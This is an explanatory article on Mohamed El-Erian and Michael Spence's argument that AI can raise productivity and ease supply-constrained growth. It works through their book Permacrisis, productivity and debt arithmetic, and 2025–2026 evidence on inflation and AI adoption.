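# Mohamed El-Erian and Michael Spence on AI and economic growth

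## The two economists and what they have written together

Mohamed El-Erian and Michael Spence are economists who argue that the world economy can no longer grow just because households and governments spend more. They think growth is now limited by how much the economy can produce, and that artificial intelligence (AI) is a powerful way to raise that limit. They made this case at greatest length in *Permacrisis: A Plan to Fix a Fractured World* (2023), which they wrote with Gordon Brown, the former British prime minister, and Reid Lidow. The book uses "permacrisis" to mean a long run of crises that feed one another, but argues that such a run can end. El-Erian and Spence have since written about AI separately, so the evidence for their shared views is the book and the interviews they gave together.

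### Two careers

Spence shared the 2001 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for his work on markets in which one side knows more than the other. His standing on growth comes from the Commission on Growth and Development, which he chaired from 2006 to 2010, according to the Hoover Institution. This independent panel set out to gather what economists and officials knew about rapid growth in poor countries. Its members included Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, and Zhou Xiaochuan, then head of China's central bank. Spence is now a senior fellow at Hoover and professor emeritus at Stanford Graduate School of Business, according to the school's *A. Michael Spence*. When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) quoted him in July on the need to steer AI, it gave his title as professor emeritus at New York University.

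El-Erian worked on debt and financial markets before turning to growth. He spent 15 years at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, and rose to deputy director, according to the Center for Global Development. He was later chief executive and joint head of investment at the bond investor PIMCO. Group of Thirty's *Mohamed A. El-Erian* credits him with coining the term "New Normal" in 2009 for the slow growth he expected in rich economies after the 2008 financial crisis. He is now a professor of practice at the Wharton School, chief economic adviser to Allianz, the insurer that owns PIMCO, and chair of Gramercy Fund Management. Some bylines still list him as president of Queens' College, Cambridge, but American University of Sharjah's *Mohamed A. El-Erian* dates that post to 2020–2025.

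### From a 2008 paper to *Permacrisis*

El-Erian and Spence's joint writing on growth goes back at least to *Growth Strategies and Dynamics* (2008), a paper for Spence's commission. They counted only 12 countries that had grown by 7 percent a year or more for some 25 years since the Second World War. At that pace income doubles in a decade. Looking mainly at China, and in less detail at India, they picked out what the successful cases had in common, including high saving and investment and workers who could move to new jobs. They gave most weight to use of the world economy. Knowledge and technology from abroad quickly raised what a country could produce, and foreign customers allowed output to grow faster than demand at home.

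The 2008 paper already contains part of the later argument about AI, that new technology raises an economy's productive limit. But the countries in that paper were catching up by using technology already in use elsewhere. An advanced economy can't get a surge in growth from AI in the same way, because it has no leader to copy.

El-Erian and Spence also warned that theories built for advanced economies could mislead governments elsewhere. They used the word "model" loosely, to mean whatever assumptions an official relies on to predict how an economy will react. Fifteen years later, Spence applied the same warning to rich countries. He said that a generation and a half of investors and policymakers had never worked in an economy short of supply, and that their mental models were out of date.

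Their next joint piece, *The Great Unequalizer*, appeared in Foreign Affairs in June 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, and differed from the book in both subject and diagnosis. They disputed the early talk of the virus as a "great equalizer". In the version that Majalla published under the same title, they cited a Federal Reserve survey in which 39 percent of workers in households earning under $40,000 had lost their jobs or been furloughed. Women had held 55 percent of the 20.5 million American jobs lost in April. Higher-paid workers were more likely to be able to work from home, which was possible in 76 percent of finance and insurance jobs but only 3 percent of jobs in food and service work. They feared that such losses would compound as the long-term unemployed dropped out of the workforce and their children fell behind in online schooling.

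The 2020 article does not mention AI, and it mentions automation and digitization only in one sentence, as something that would add to the employment problem. El-Erian and Spence worried then that poorer households would consume less and that weak demand would slow the recovery. By 2023 they worried instead that the economy could not produce enough to meet demand. These views can be consistent, because Washington had spent heavily on relief in the meantime (the 2020 article already put fiscal and monetary support at nearly $6 trillion), and customers came back faster than suppliers could serve them. But the change shows that the two had not held the supply argument throughout the pandemic. They kept their concern from 2020 with who gains and who loses, and their call for programs to retrain workers.

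The book grew out of frequent calls between El-Erian and Brown during the pandemic. Spence, an old friend of El-Erian's, joined them. At the book's Cambridge launch, El-Erian said the calls were weekly, according to Gates Cambridge's *How can we get out of the permacrisis?* (2023). In McKinsey Global Institute's podcast with both men, *Is the world facing a state of permacrisis?*, Spence recalled that about a year and a half in, El-Erian proposed a book and then pointed out that nobody had taken notes. The book came out on 28 September 2023.

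El-Erian told the podcast that he would have preferred the title *Changing the Equation*. The equation he imagined had the crises on the left and three causes on the right: growth that is neither inclusive nor durable, repeated mistakes in managing national economies, and too little coordination between countries. The book has a part on each cause.

The two spoke together to the London newspaper City A.M. around publication, and to Martin Reeves of the BCG Henderson Institute about, among other things, how to spread the benefits of AI. The McKinsey conversation, in which they look back on 2023, is the most detailed. They also discussed AI with James Manyika of Google in a talk that appears in cotalks.dev's *Dialogues on Technology and Society*. According to *How could AI impact the global economy?*, an unsigned write-up of that talk, Spence said that from a macroeconomic point of view AI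 "looks like close to a silver bullet". The write-up appears to be machine-generated, so the quotation may not be exact. If it is accurate, Spence was much more positive there than in an interview about the book, published in The Jordan Times as *Industrial policy, AI and growth models* (2023), where he saw no silver bullets.

### Whose argument the AI case is

The three senior authors each led one part of the book. El-Erian confirmed the podcast host's guess that Spence had led on growth, El-Erian on economic management and Brown on global governance. Lidow, who El-Erian said had not been on the calls, came in to give the three authors' writing a single voice.

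AI belongs to the growth part, so the case for it is mainly Spence's, as his other writing also suggests. Seven weeks before the book came out, he published his own column on AI, *AI and the Productivity Imperative* (2023), and he was already working on an article about AI with Manyika. A year later, in *AI's Promise for the Global Economy*, Spence (2024) called AI "our best chance at relaxing the supply-side constraints" that had slowed growth and fed inflation. Writing alone, he ranked AI more firmly above the alternatives than he and El-Erian did in their joint interviews, where they placed it alongside advances in the life sciences and the shift to clean energy.

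Spence told his interviewer, though, that all the authors "take responsibility for the views expressed throughout" the book. When El-Erian introduced it on the University of Cambridge's website, he put "harnessing strides in artificial intelligence" first among the ways to achieve better growth, and at the launch he spoke of AI giving people anywhere "a tutor in their pocket". It seems most likely that Spence built the productivity argument and that El-Erian endorsed it and added his own concern with how governments and central banks handle the change.

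No column on AI or productivity under both names has turned up. Spence's author page at Project Syndicate, which has published both men for years, lists only solo columns for the second half of 2024. El-Erian's page lists one joint column from the same months, written with Brown, on reforming multilateral institutions. The two have continued to write about AI separately. In July 2025, Spence returned to how AI's gains are shared, in a column that Basis Point Insight ran as *Can AI Deliver Broad-Based Prosperity?* El-Erian (2026) wrote that AI could unlock growth on a scale nobody had imagined, and that mismanaging it could be costly.

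### The terms of the argument

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. If a bakery's staff work a combined 32 hours a day and bake 640 loaves, they produce 20 loaves an hour. A better oven that lets them bake 800 loaves in the same hours raises productivity by a quarter. The adjustment for inflation keeps a higher price for the same 640 loaves from counting as a rise in productivity.

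For a whole economy, output equals hours worked multiplied by output per hour, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of two others:

growth of output ≈ growth of hours worked + growth of labour productivity

Spence's core argument in the podcast is that, with populations ageing and workers scarce, faster growth has to come from productivity. In a hypothetical economy where retirements cut hours worked by 0.5 percent a year and productivity rises by 1 percent, output grows by only 0.5 percent. If productivity growth doubled to 2 percent, output growth would triple to 1.5 percent.

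Supply elasticity describes how much output rises when demand and prices rise. Economists usually calculate it as the percentage change in output divided by the percentage change in price. A streaming service has a very high elasticity because it can take on a million new viewers without charging more. Ocean shipping had a low elasticity during the pandemic. Spence recalled that the price of sending a container across the Pacific rose from about $2,000 to $10,000 or more, because nobody can add ships and port space in a few months. An economy is supply-constrained when much of it has low elasticity, so that extra demand mostly raises prices. On the McKinsey Global Institute podcast, El-Erian defined this as supply being "not sufficiently flexible for the demand side".

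Tradable sectors produce things that can be sold across borders, such as cars and software. Non-tradable sectors serve local customers, as hairdressers, hospitals and roofing firms do. Much of the book's argument depends on this distinction, because the authors find that American productivity has grown much faster in the tradable sectors, while most people work in the non-tradable ones. In passages that Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, quotes in *AI Is The Way Out Of Low Growth And Inflation*, they put the non-tradable sectors at two-thirds of the US economy and nearly 80 percent of its jobs. Those shares imply that a worker in the tradable sectors produces about twice as much, by value, as one in the non-tradable sectors.

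A technology that transforms only software and factories would disappoint because the tradable sectors make up only a third of the economy. A 3 percent productivity gain confined to those sectors adds about 1 percent to the total, while the same gain in the non-tradable sectors adds about 2 percent.

### The joint case in four premises

Stripped of its detail, the argument the two men share runs as follows.

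1. Supply now limits growth. For years after the 2008 crisis the world economy lacked demand, and since the pandemic, for reasons that include ageing workforces and costlier trade, it has lacked supply. Both men said so in City A.M.'s *Are we in the age of the 'permacrisis'?*.
2. AI can raise productivity broadly, including in the non-tradable sectors where it has stalled. The authors expect this to come mostly through augmentation, meaning that AI makes workers more productive instead of replacing them.
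3. The gains can arrive soon enough to matter, before the forces slowing growth have done lasting damage.
4. Policy can secure the gains and spread them. El-Erian spoke to City A.M. of "dynamic regulation" that keeps up with the technology, and Spence of the large technology firms, whose cooperation he thinks essential because they own the computing power.

The conclusion depends on all of these. If demand were still the bottleneck, tools that let fewer people do the same work could raise unemployment before they raised growth. If AI spread no further than earlier digital technology did, most workers would be in sectors it had barely touched, and the authors warn of such a "dual economy". Spence told his interviewer in 2023 that the diffusion of AI across firms and sectors, and into the way people work, "is not assured".

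The claim about timing has the least support in what they have said together. When asked about it at the book's release, Spence granted that the forces holding back growth might be stronger in the short run and called the matter a question of time horizon. He first gave a date later, in the 2024 article, speaking only for himself. His best guess was that AI might begin to have a meaningful effect on labour productivity by the end of the decade.

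## Why they think supply now limits growth

El-Erian and Spence's first premise is that the world economy had spare capacity for decades and lost it gradually, and that the loss became apparent only when demand surged after the pandemic. Spence described this history on the McKinsey Global Institute podcast, where El-Erian agreed with him.

### How spare capacity built up and faded

Spence says that emerging economies, above all China, brought a huge amount of productive capacity into world markets over three to four decades, though in Project Syndicate's *Michael Spence Says More…* he spoke of two. When shoppers in Europe or America wanted more shoes or televisions, new factories could supply them at little extra cost, so demand could rise without pushing up prices. He thinks this capacity kept world growth fairly strong while productivity was weakening.

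The 2008 financial crisis then made the weakness harder to see. Households and banks spent less while they repaired their damaged finances, and an economy with too little spending doesn't reach its productive limit. Meanwhile, emerging economies were holding prices down less than before. Populations were ageing in countries that produce more than 75 percent of world output. Retirement reduces supply more than demand, because baby boomers stop working but keep consuming. Many working-age people had also begun to avoid jobs that were inflexible, stressful, dangerous or badly paid, which added to labour shortages.

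Firms and governments were also starting to pay for safer supply chains. A carmaker that buys all its chips from the cheapest plant may add a second supplier in a friendlier country. It gains some protection against a blockade or an export ban but pays more for the same number of chips. Spence called this kind of diversification very expensive and said it takes years.

Demand jumped after the pandemic. The US government added large programs for infrastructure, semiconductors and clean energy on top of pandemic relief, and people had months of postponed spending to catch up on. Spence said "the supply side just couldn't keep up."

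El-Erian puts part of the blame on governments. He told the podcast that no advanced economy except Germany had seriously invested in its infrastructure and people for about 20 years. Instead, countries competed to become financial centres, and even small ones such as Iceland let finance grow to a multiple of their GDP. The neglect was easy to continue after 2008 because demand was weak, so governments and central banks could put money into the economy without causing inflation.

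He gave no investment figures to support this. The timing roughly fits, since American productivity growth began to slow around 2005, but that doesn't show that finance caused the slowdown. If he is right, governments can reverse part of the constraint by building ports and training workers, though they can do little about the aging of the population.

### What slow productivity growth costs

Spence and Manyika wrote in a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay that American productivity grew by 1.73 percent a year in the decade before the financial crisis and by 0.53 percent a year in the decade before the pandemic. Because economic growth is roughly the sum of growth in hours worked and growth in productivity, that slowdown would lower economic growth by about 1.2 percentage points a year if hours grew at the same rate.

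If hours worked grow by 0.5 percent a year, output grows by 2.23 percent a year at the earlier productivity rate and by 1.03 percent at the later one. Over ten years, that adds up to growth of about 25 percent and 11 percent, respectively. The table shows what happens if hours stay flat or fall.

| Yearly change in hours worked | Ten-year output growth if productivity rises 1.73% a year | Ten-year output growth if productivity rises 0.53% a year |
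|---|---|---|
| +0.5% | 25% | 11% |
| 0 | 19% | 5% |
| −0.5% | 13% | 0.3% |

At the lower rate of productivity growth, an economy where total hours worked are shrinking is hardly any bigger after a decade. If its population shrank as fast as its hours, output per person would still rise by about 5 percent. But in an ageing country, hours fall while most of the people remain, so each worker has to support more retirees.

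Official US figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) show a milder slowdown. *Productivity and Costs* (BLS, 2026) puts productivity growth at 1.5 percent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, almost three times the essay's figure for the decade before the pandemic. The BLS measure covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76 percent of GDP, and leaves out government, non-profit institutions and households. Even if the essay's figure covers the whole economy, this difference in coverage can't explain the whole gap, because productivity in the excluded quarter would have had to fall by about 2.5 percent a year. Differences in dates or method may account for the rest.

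If hours worked grow by 0.5 percent a year, the economy would grow by 22 percent over ten years at the official rate of productivity growth, twice as much as at the essay's rate. The official rate is still below the average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947, so productivity growth slowed on that measure too. But the near-stagnation in the essay's figures is much less certain than the slowdown.

### From scarce supply to costlier debt

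Spence told City A.M. that in a supply-constrained economy, inflation is "a threat lurking in the background". If total spending grows by 5 percent a year, prices rise by about 2 percent when output can grow by 3 percent, but by about 4 percent when output can grow by only 1 percent. To bring inflation back to 2 percent, the central bank then has to raise interest rates until spending grows by only 3 percent.

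Higher interest rates reach the government as it replaces maturing debt with new borrowing. If a government owes the equivalent of one year's GDP and balances its budget apart from interest, its debt-to-GDP ratio changes each year by roughly the interest rate minus the growth rate of total spending in the economy. With an interest rate of 2 percent and spending growth of 5 percent, the ratio falls by about 3 percentage points a year. If the rate rises to 4 percent and spending growth slows to 3 percent, the ratio instead rises by about 1 point a year, even though the budget apart from interest is still balanced.

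Manyika and Spence expected this squeeze to shrink public investment, which would weaken supply further. They also thought it would make the shift to clean energy almost impossible, because the International Energy Agency projected that the shift would require an extra $3 trillion a year in capital spending.

Ageing doesn't always lead to inflation. Japan has a shrinking labour force, and El-Erian himself recalled its period of deflation. If people save more for a long retirement and firms invest less because their market is shrinking, demand can fall as fast as supply. One reply, based on Spence's account, is that Japan aged while Chinese capacity was still holding down prices everywhere, which would make its past a poor guide to a world in which most large economies age together. That is reasonable, but it means the argument that ageing leads to inflation depends on a situation with no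 close precedent.

### Was the inflation of 2021 to 2023 transitory?

Central banks at first called the inflation of 2021 transitory, expecting it to pass without much action from them. El-Erian thinks they lost eight months that way. American inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022.

Michael Chui, the McKinsey podcast's host, presented the case for what he called "Team Transitory", the people who had said inflation would be transitory. In this argument, if supply problems caused the inflation and eventually cleared, those people were right except about how long it would take.

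El-Erian said that "transitory" is "a behavioral concept" rather than "a time concept", because calling inflation transitory tells people they can ignore it. But firms changed how they set prices, and wage behaviour and interest rates changed too. He added that nearly all inflation is transitory if the only test is that it ends, and that nobody should tell people queuing at food banks, after food inflation of up to 20 percent, that it is transitory.

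This is a good argument against the advice central banks gave in 2021. It is weaker support for the claim that the supply shortage is lasting, because even a temporary shock can change how firms set prices.

Spence accepted that some of the supply problems were temporary, including the semiconductor shortage, China's Covid closures and the high price of shipping a container across the Pacific. That price fell back to about $3,000 before trouble in the Red Sea pushed it up again. But he argued that these bottlenecks made it easy to overlook slower changes in demographics and productivity, which would not clear up by themselves.

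Later data support Team Transitory more than the two men allowed. Euro area inflation had fallen to 2.1 percent by October 2025, and BLS's *Consumer Price Index* (2026) put US inflation at 2.4 percent in February 2026. Higher interest rates helped by holding back spending, yet US nonfarm business output still grew by 3.1 percent in 2023, 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.7 percent in 2025, according to BLS. Hours worked did not grow in 2024, so all of that year's growth came from productivity. An economy already at a fixed supply limit could not have grown that much while inflation fell.

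Some price pressure remained. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) reported that prices excluding food and energy were still 3.0 percent higher in December 2025 than a year earlier, as measured by the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, the Federal Reserve's preferred gauge.

### Which headwinds have lasted

Productivity growth has picked up in the United States. Output per hour rose by 2.3 percent in 2025 and by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2 percent a year, back to its average since 1947. *Q1 2026* (2026), a review of the data, puts the current trend at 2.5 percent and notes that it will rival the strong years from 1997 to 2005 if it continues. So Spence's premise about productivity fits the US economy of the 2010s better than that of 2026.

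Slow growth in labour supply looks more lasting. American hours worked rose by only 0.2 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Europe's population is shrinking, according to the World Economic Forum's *We asked 5 economists about long-term economic trends. Here's what they said*. The Forum also cites a survey in which 63 percent of businesses named difficulty in attracting the right workers as their most significant barrier to growth. But Nela Richardson, chief economist of ADP Research Institute, pointed out to the Forum that the working population is growing in Africa and Asia. The shortage is mainly in rich countries and China, and migration or trade could ease it.

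The American pay figures don't fit a simple shortage of workers either. Workers who are hard to replace should be able to bargain for a larger share of what they produce. Yet in the third quarter of 2026 pay made up 53.0 percent of nonfarm business output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent after inflation, less than half as fast as productivity. The share can fall for other reasons, such as a shift towards businesses that need few staff. Still, hours worked may be growing slowly partly because firms want less labour. If so, Spence's remedy of doing more with fewer workers would fit the problem less well.

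The evidence so far suggests that trade is being rerouted more than reduced. Ralph Ossa, chief economist of the World Trade Organization, told the Forum in 2025 that the world economy was fragmenting but that "we don't see yet any de-globalisation". Governments were moving towards it, though. In 2024 the G20 countries introduced 2,402 measures that distorted trade and 634 that freed it. The United States then imposed steep tariffs in 2025, and Ossa's remark came too early to reflect their full effect.

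Spence's argument is about cost rather than the volume of trade, so rerouting can be enough to support it. If an American retailer stops buying lamps from China at $10 and buys them from Vietnam at $11, both the value of trade and the cost of lamps rise. Prices are therefore the better test. Eurostat's *Annual inflation up to 4.0% in the euro area* (2026) reports that euro-area prices for industrial goods other than energy rose only 1.2 percent in the year to October 2026. That is little sign of costlier supply chains, though Europe may be benefiting from goods that tariffs have kept out of America.

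### The return of inflation in 2026

Inflation has risen again since war began in the Middle East in early 2026, for different reasons on each side of the Atlantic. In the euro area it reached 4.0 percent in October. Without energy the rate was 2.3 percent, slightly lower than a year earlier, so energy accounts for the whole increase over those 12 months. Xinhua's *Eurozone inflation falls to 3.7 pct in November* (2026) reported the first decline in five months. Bert Colijn, an economist at the bank ING, said firms were mostly absorbing higher energy costs in their profit margins, but warned they might only be delaying price rises.

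American inflation is broader. The PCE index rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October, up from 2.9 percent in December 2025. Without food and energy it rose by 3.3 percent, a three-year high, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). Tariffs, energy and strong demand are likelier causes than labour costs. Demand was strong enough for GDP to grow at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter. Labour cost per unit of output rose by only 2.4 percent in the year to that quarter, because productivity offset much of the increase in pay.

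Policymakers are now having a version of the 2021 argument. Some regard the tariffs and supply shocks as temporary, while others fear that higher inflation is becoming embedded, which was El-Erian's worry about behaviour. The Federal Reserve raised its benchmark rate by a quarter of a point in September, as Cameron reported in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (2026), and markets expect another increase on 9 December. Supply shocks are making borrowing costlier, as one would expect from Spence's account, but war and tariffs are doing more damage in 2026 than ageing or weak productivity.

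## How AI is supposed to raise productivity, and whether it is doing so

El-Erian and Spence expect AI to raise productivity one task at a time. Spence told the Washington AI Network (2023) podcast that doctors could save a lot of time if AI wrote the first draft of their reports. He also described a study of customer-service agents by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and colleagues, in which half the agents got help from an AI system trained on recordings of earlier calls. Their productivity rose sharply, and the least experienced agents gained most.

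A few tasks like these can't change a whole economy. Spence argued in 2024 that only a general-purpose technology, one with uses in every sector and kind of work, can raise productivity everywhere. He thinks generative AI qualifies because it can switch subjects within a conversation and people can use it without technical training.

### Why the non-tradable sectors matter most

According to a passage that Gardels quotes from the book, America's non-tradable sectors have been in a "productivity backwater" for more than 20 years. The book presents bringing digital tools into these sectors, where most people work, as the best chance of closing the productivity gap with the tradable sectors.

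Suppose productivity grows by 3 percent a year in the tradable sectors and by 0.2 percent in the non-tradable ones. Weighting each by its share of output, one-third and two-thirds, gives the total:

(1/3 × 3%) + (2/3 × 0.2%) ≈ 1.1%

If AI adds one percentage point to productivity growth in the tradable sectors, total productivity growth rises to about 1.5 percent. The same gain in the non-tradable sectors raises it to 1.8 percent.

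Spence's own figures complicate this argument. In his 2024 essay, productivity growth fell from 4.27 percent a year between 1998 and 2007 to 1.23 percent in the 2010s in the tradable sectors, and from 0.73 percent to about zero in the non-tradable sectors. With the same weights, the tradable sectors account for about 1 percentage point of the slowdown and the non-tradable sectors for only half a point. So AI could restore most of the lost growth without being used on building sites or in care homes, though most workers would then see little of it directly. The sizes are doubtful, because Spence's total for the 2010s, 0.38 percent a year, is far below the official rate for nonfarm businesses.

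The weights also change over time. When a sector becomes more productive, its prices tend to fall, and unless customers buy much more, its share of spending shrinks. For example, Cambridge economist Diane Coyle notes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of British GDP and printing 0.5 percent, although the economy could not work without them. If the tradable share in the example fell from a third to a quarter, total productivity growth would drop from 1.1 to 0.9 percent, even if productivity growth within each sector stayed the same. This makes it more important for AI to reach the slower sectors.

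### Growth and public debt

In his September 2026 column, El-Erian listed high debt among the problems that AI could help solve in the long run. He apparently went further in the Google-hosted talk with Spence and Manyika. According to *How could AI impact the global economy?*, a machine-generated write-up of the talk, he said that a large productivity shock could raise the whole path of growth, and he presented this as a way out of the debts his generation is leaving behind.

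The table shows how this could work for a government that owes 120 percent of GDP, the ratio Spence's essay gives for the United States. Growth here includes inflation, because governments owe and repay debt in money terms.

| GDP growth, including inflation | Interest rate on the debt | Debt after ten years, if the budget balances before interest | Debt after ten years, with a deficit of 3% of GDP before interest |
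|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 120% of GDP | 150% of GDP |
| 5% | 4% | 109% | 138% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 114% | 144% |
| 5% | 5% | 120% | 150% |

An extra percentage point of growth helps a good deal, but the benefit disappears if interest rates also rise by a point. With a deficit of 3 percent, debt keeps rising in every case. Lower inflation, the other benefit Spence hopes for, would also reduce the help from faster growth. If AI raised real growth by a point and lowered inflation by a point, GDP in money terms would grow no faster than before, and the debt ratio would improve only if interest rates fell.

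Spence wrote in 2024 that AI could indirectly lower real interest rates by relaxing the limits on supply. So far, AI has put upward pressure on rates, because companies have to pay for data centers long before the productivity gains arrive. El-Erian says borrowing by the big technology firms has already helped push up borrowing costs, including mortgage rates. The IMF (2026) warned in its magazine that electricity shortages could delay the spread of AI and keep core inflation higher.

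Interest rates could stay higher even if AI succeeds, since people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that the prospect of an AI boom raises the risk-free rate by about half a percentage point. In their scenarios, the boom adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative growth by 2030, so it would still ease a government's debt burden. But if investors expect a boom that never comes, governments would pay higher rates without the extra growth.

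### How much growth, and how soon

Spence called his 2024 forecast of visible effects by the end of the decade "just a guess", based on patterns of investment. A year earlier, he and Manyika had made a similar forecast, writing that AI could become a leading driver of global prosperity "by the beginning of the next decade" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2024). In *Nobel Laureate Michael Spence on how AI is redefining the global economy* (2025), an interview with MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, he again said that the big effects of a new technology take many years, because people have to change how they work and much of the benefit comes from later inventions that build on the first one.

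Economists disagree far more about the size of the effect. The best-known low estimate is from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who in 2024 expected AI to raise American productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Price of Thinking's *Productivity growth* explains the method, which multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks and that firms could profitably automate about a quarter of those soon, or about 5 percent of all tasks. His result therefore implies an average saving of about 14 percent on those tasks.

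The debt example requires one extra point of growth a year, which adds up to about 10 percent over a decade. By the same method, AI could deliver that by saving 40 percent on a quarter of all tasks. This would have looked implausible with the systems Acemoglu was assessing, but AI has improved so much since then that his estimate is now mainly of historical interest as a judgment of what AI can do. His caution about how much of that capability firms will use has held up better.

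*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) gives a wider scale. Korinek, Jones and colleagues wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The table takes its shares of tasks from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) and its growth rates from Coyle.

| Scenario | Share of tasks done with AI by 2030 | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Yearly GDP growth by 2030 |
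|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 5.4% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% higher | 15.4% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios, which hardly differ before 2028, so weak figures in 2026 are consistent with all three. Korinek and colleagues also find that faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme case, because research still depends on physical work. They call this a likely lower bound. Even so, El-Erian, who repeats Manyika's description of AI as an "invention machine for inventions", may have to wait longer for that part of the gain.

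Physical work is one example of what economists call a weak link, a step that limits the whole process however fast the others become. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that software is only about 2 percent of the American economy. If AI made all of it free, the direct saving would be a one-time gain of about 2 percent of GDP. Firms would use more software if it were free, but a builder with a free design program would still have to wait for permits and concrete. Chad Jones, who co-wrote the Anthropic scenarios, has also written a paper on weak links with Christopher Tonetti. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that paper's estimate that output would be about 4 percent higher by 2040.

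At the other end, some people in the AI industry predict growth of 10 percent a year or more. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are "extremely bullish" about the technology but consider such growth extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They say it would require several things to happen together, including automation spreading quickly through the whole economy and people continuing to spend heavily on whatever had been automated. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast, and point out that 4.7 percent a year would double income in 15 years.

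El-Erian and Spence's case needs much less than that. Even half a point of extra growth would be useful, and it is about what many people expect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of five groups, including academic economists, employees of AI companies and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, against 2.0 percent in typical medium-term forecasts. If interest rates stayed the same, half a point of extra growth would lower the debt in the first row of the debt table from 120 to about 114 percent of GDP over ten years. Spence seems to have had faster growth in mind. According to the write-up of the Google talk, he cited a Congressional Budget Office figure of about 4 percent growth if AI spreads through the whole economy.

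### Extra output that nobody needs

Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, doubts that AI will raise measured growth at all. In a February 2025 column for Project Syndicate, he argued that much economic activity is a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If one law firm uses AI to search every precedent, its opponent will too, so both work harder on the case and neither client is better off. Turner says the same of marketing departments competing for customers.

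This is a serious problem for a forecast based on lawyers and advertisers, but it matters less for the sectors that AI should reach, according to the book. A hospital that saves its nurses an hour of paperwork doesn't create an extra hour of work for another hospital. Turner also overstates the historical case when he says that no earlier wave of computing measurably raised medium-term growth. Coyle credits the spread of the internet with adding about a percentage point a year to American growth in the late 1990s.

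Coyle raises a different objection, that almost all studies of AI and growth look at supply and few ask what the higher productivity is for. Growth comes from meeting needs that people still have, and once a technology has met a need cheaply, people spend their money on other things. El-Erian and Spence can answer part of this, because an ageing population has an unmet need for care. But Coyle expects value to shift towards human relationships, and care depends heavily on those. If she is right, people will spend more of their income on the work that AI improves least.

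### What the 2026 evidence shows

El-Erian wrote in September that the diffusion of AI has been "very broad" but "rather shallow", so that much of its potential remains unused. He credited a Google study, almost certainly *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* by Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026). They took about 15 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April and sorted them by occupation and task. The occupations in which people used AI account for 88 percent of American jobs. In the median such occupation, people used it for 21 percent of the tasks.

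Axios' *Google* (2026) reported the second figure as the average worker using AI for 21 percent of tasks, which makes AI use sound deeper than it is. Iscenko and colleagues counted a task if at least 25 people worldwide had used Google's AI for it. A task can meet that threshold even if nearly everyone in the occupation still does it without AI. But the data also leave out most paid use by businesses, where use may be deepest.

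Manyika co-wrote the Google study, and Google's *AI & Economy Research Program* lists El-Erian, Spence and Coyle as academic advisers, so the study is not an outside assessment. But Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, using a national survey of workers. They found AI in use across many occupations and tasks, but within most of them fewer than half of workers had adopted it. They also warn that studies of chat logs tend to assign conversations to generic activities common to many occupations, which could lead Google's study to overstate how widely AI is used.

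The gaps are largest in non-tradable sectors, where the book's argument most depends on AI spreading. Home health aides, fast-food workers, cashiers and retail salespeople were among the groups that used Google's AI least relative to their share of employment. There are exceptions, such as car mechanics who photograph worn parts and ask for a diagnosis. Still, the pattern in 2026 looks much like the one Spence warned of in 2023, when he said there would be no productivity surge if technology and finance moved ahead while other sectors lagged.

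Even heavy use of AI may not produce much more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code was evidently not the only constraint on new software, as the weak-link argument would predict. Programming is among the occupations that use AI most, so a large gap there is a bad sign for sectors that have barely started using it.

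Company profits show a similar pattern. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, no more than the year before. Profits are an imperfect test, though, because competition can force a firm to pass its savings on to customers. The economy would then be more productive without any company reporting a gain.

National figures don't show whether AI is raising American productivity. Productivity began growing faster at the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, and the latest yearly rate shows no further acceleration. AI may still be contributing something, and growth might have slowed without it. Iscenko and colleagues see signs of a "new Solow paradox", after Robert Solow's remark in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

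### If the gains never reach the statistics

Spence now thinks that this may last. He told the Straits Times columnist Vikram Khanna that AI's benefits might barely show up in national income figures for years (Khanna 2026, *Now you see it, now you don't*). He gave the example of a computer that still costs $1,500 but does vastly more than one did 20 years ago. Statisticians in the United States do adjust computer prices for quality, so his better example is medicine, where a more accurate diagnosis is much harder to put into a price index. Spence expects better health care and more free time for doctors, but no data to prove that anything important happened.

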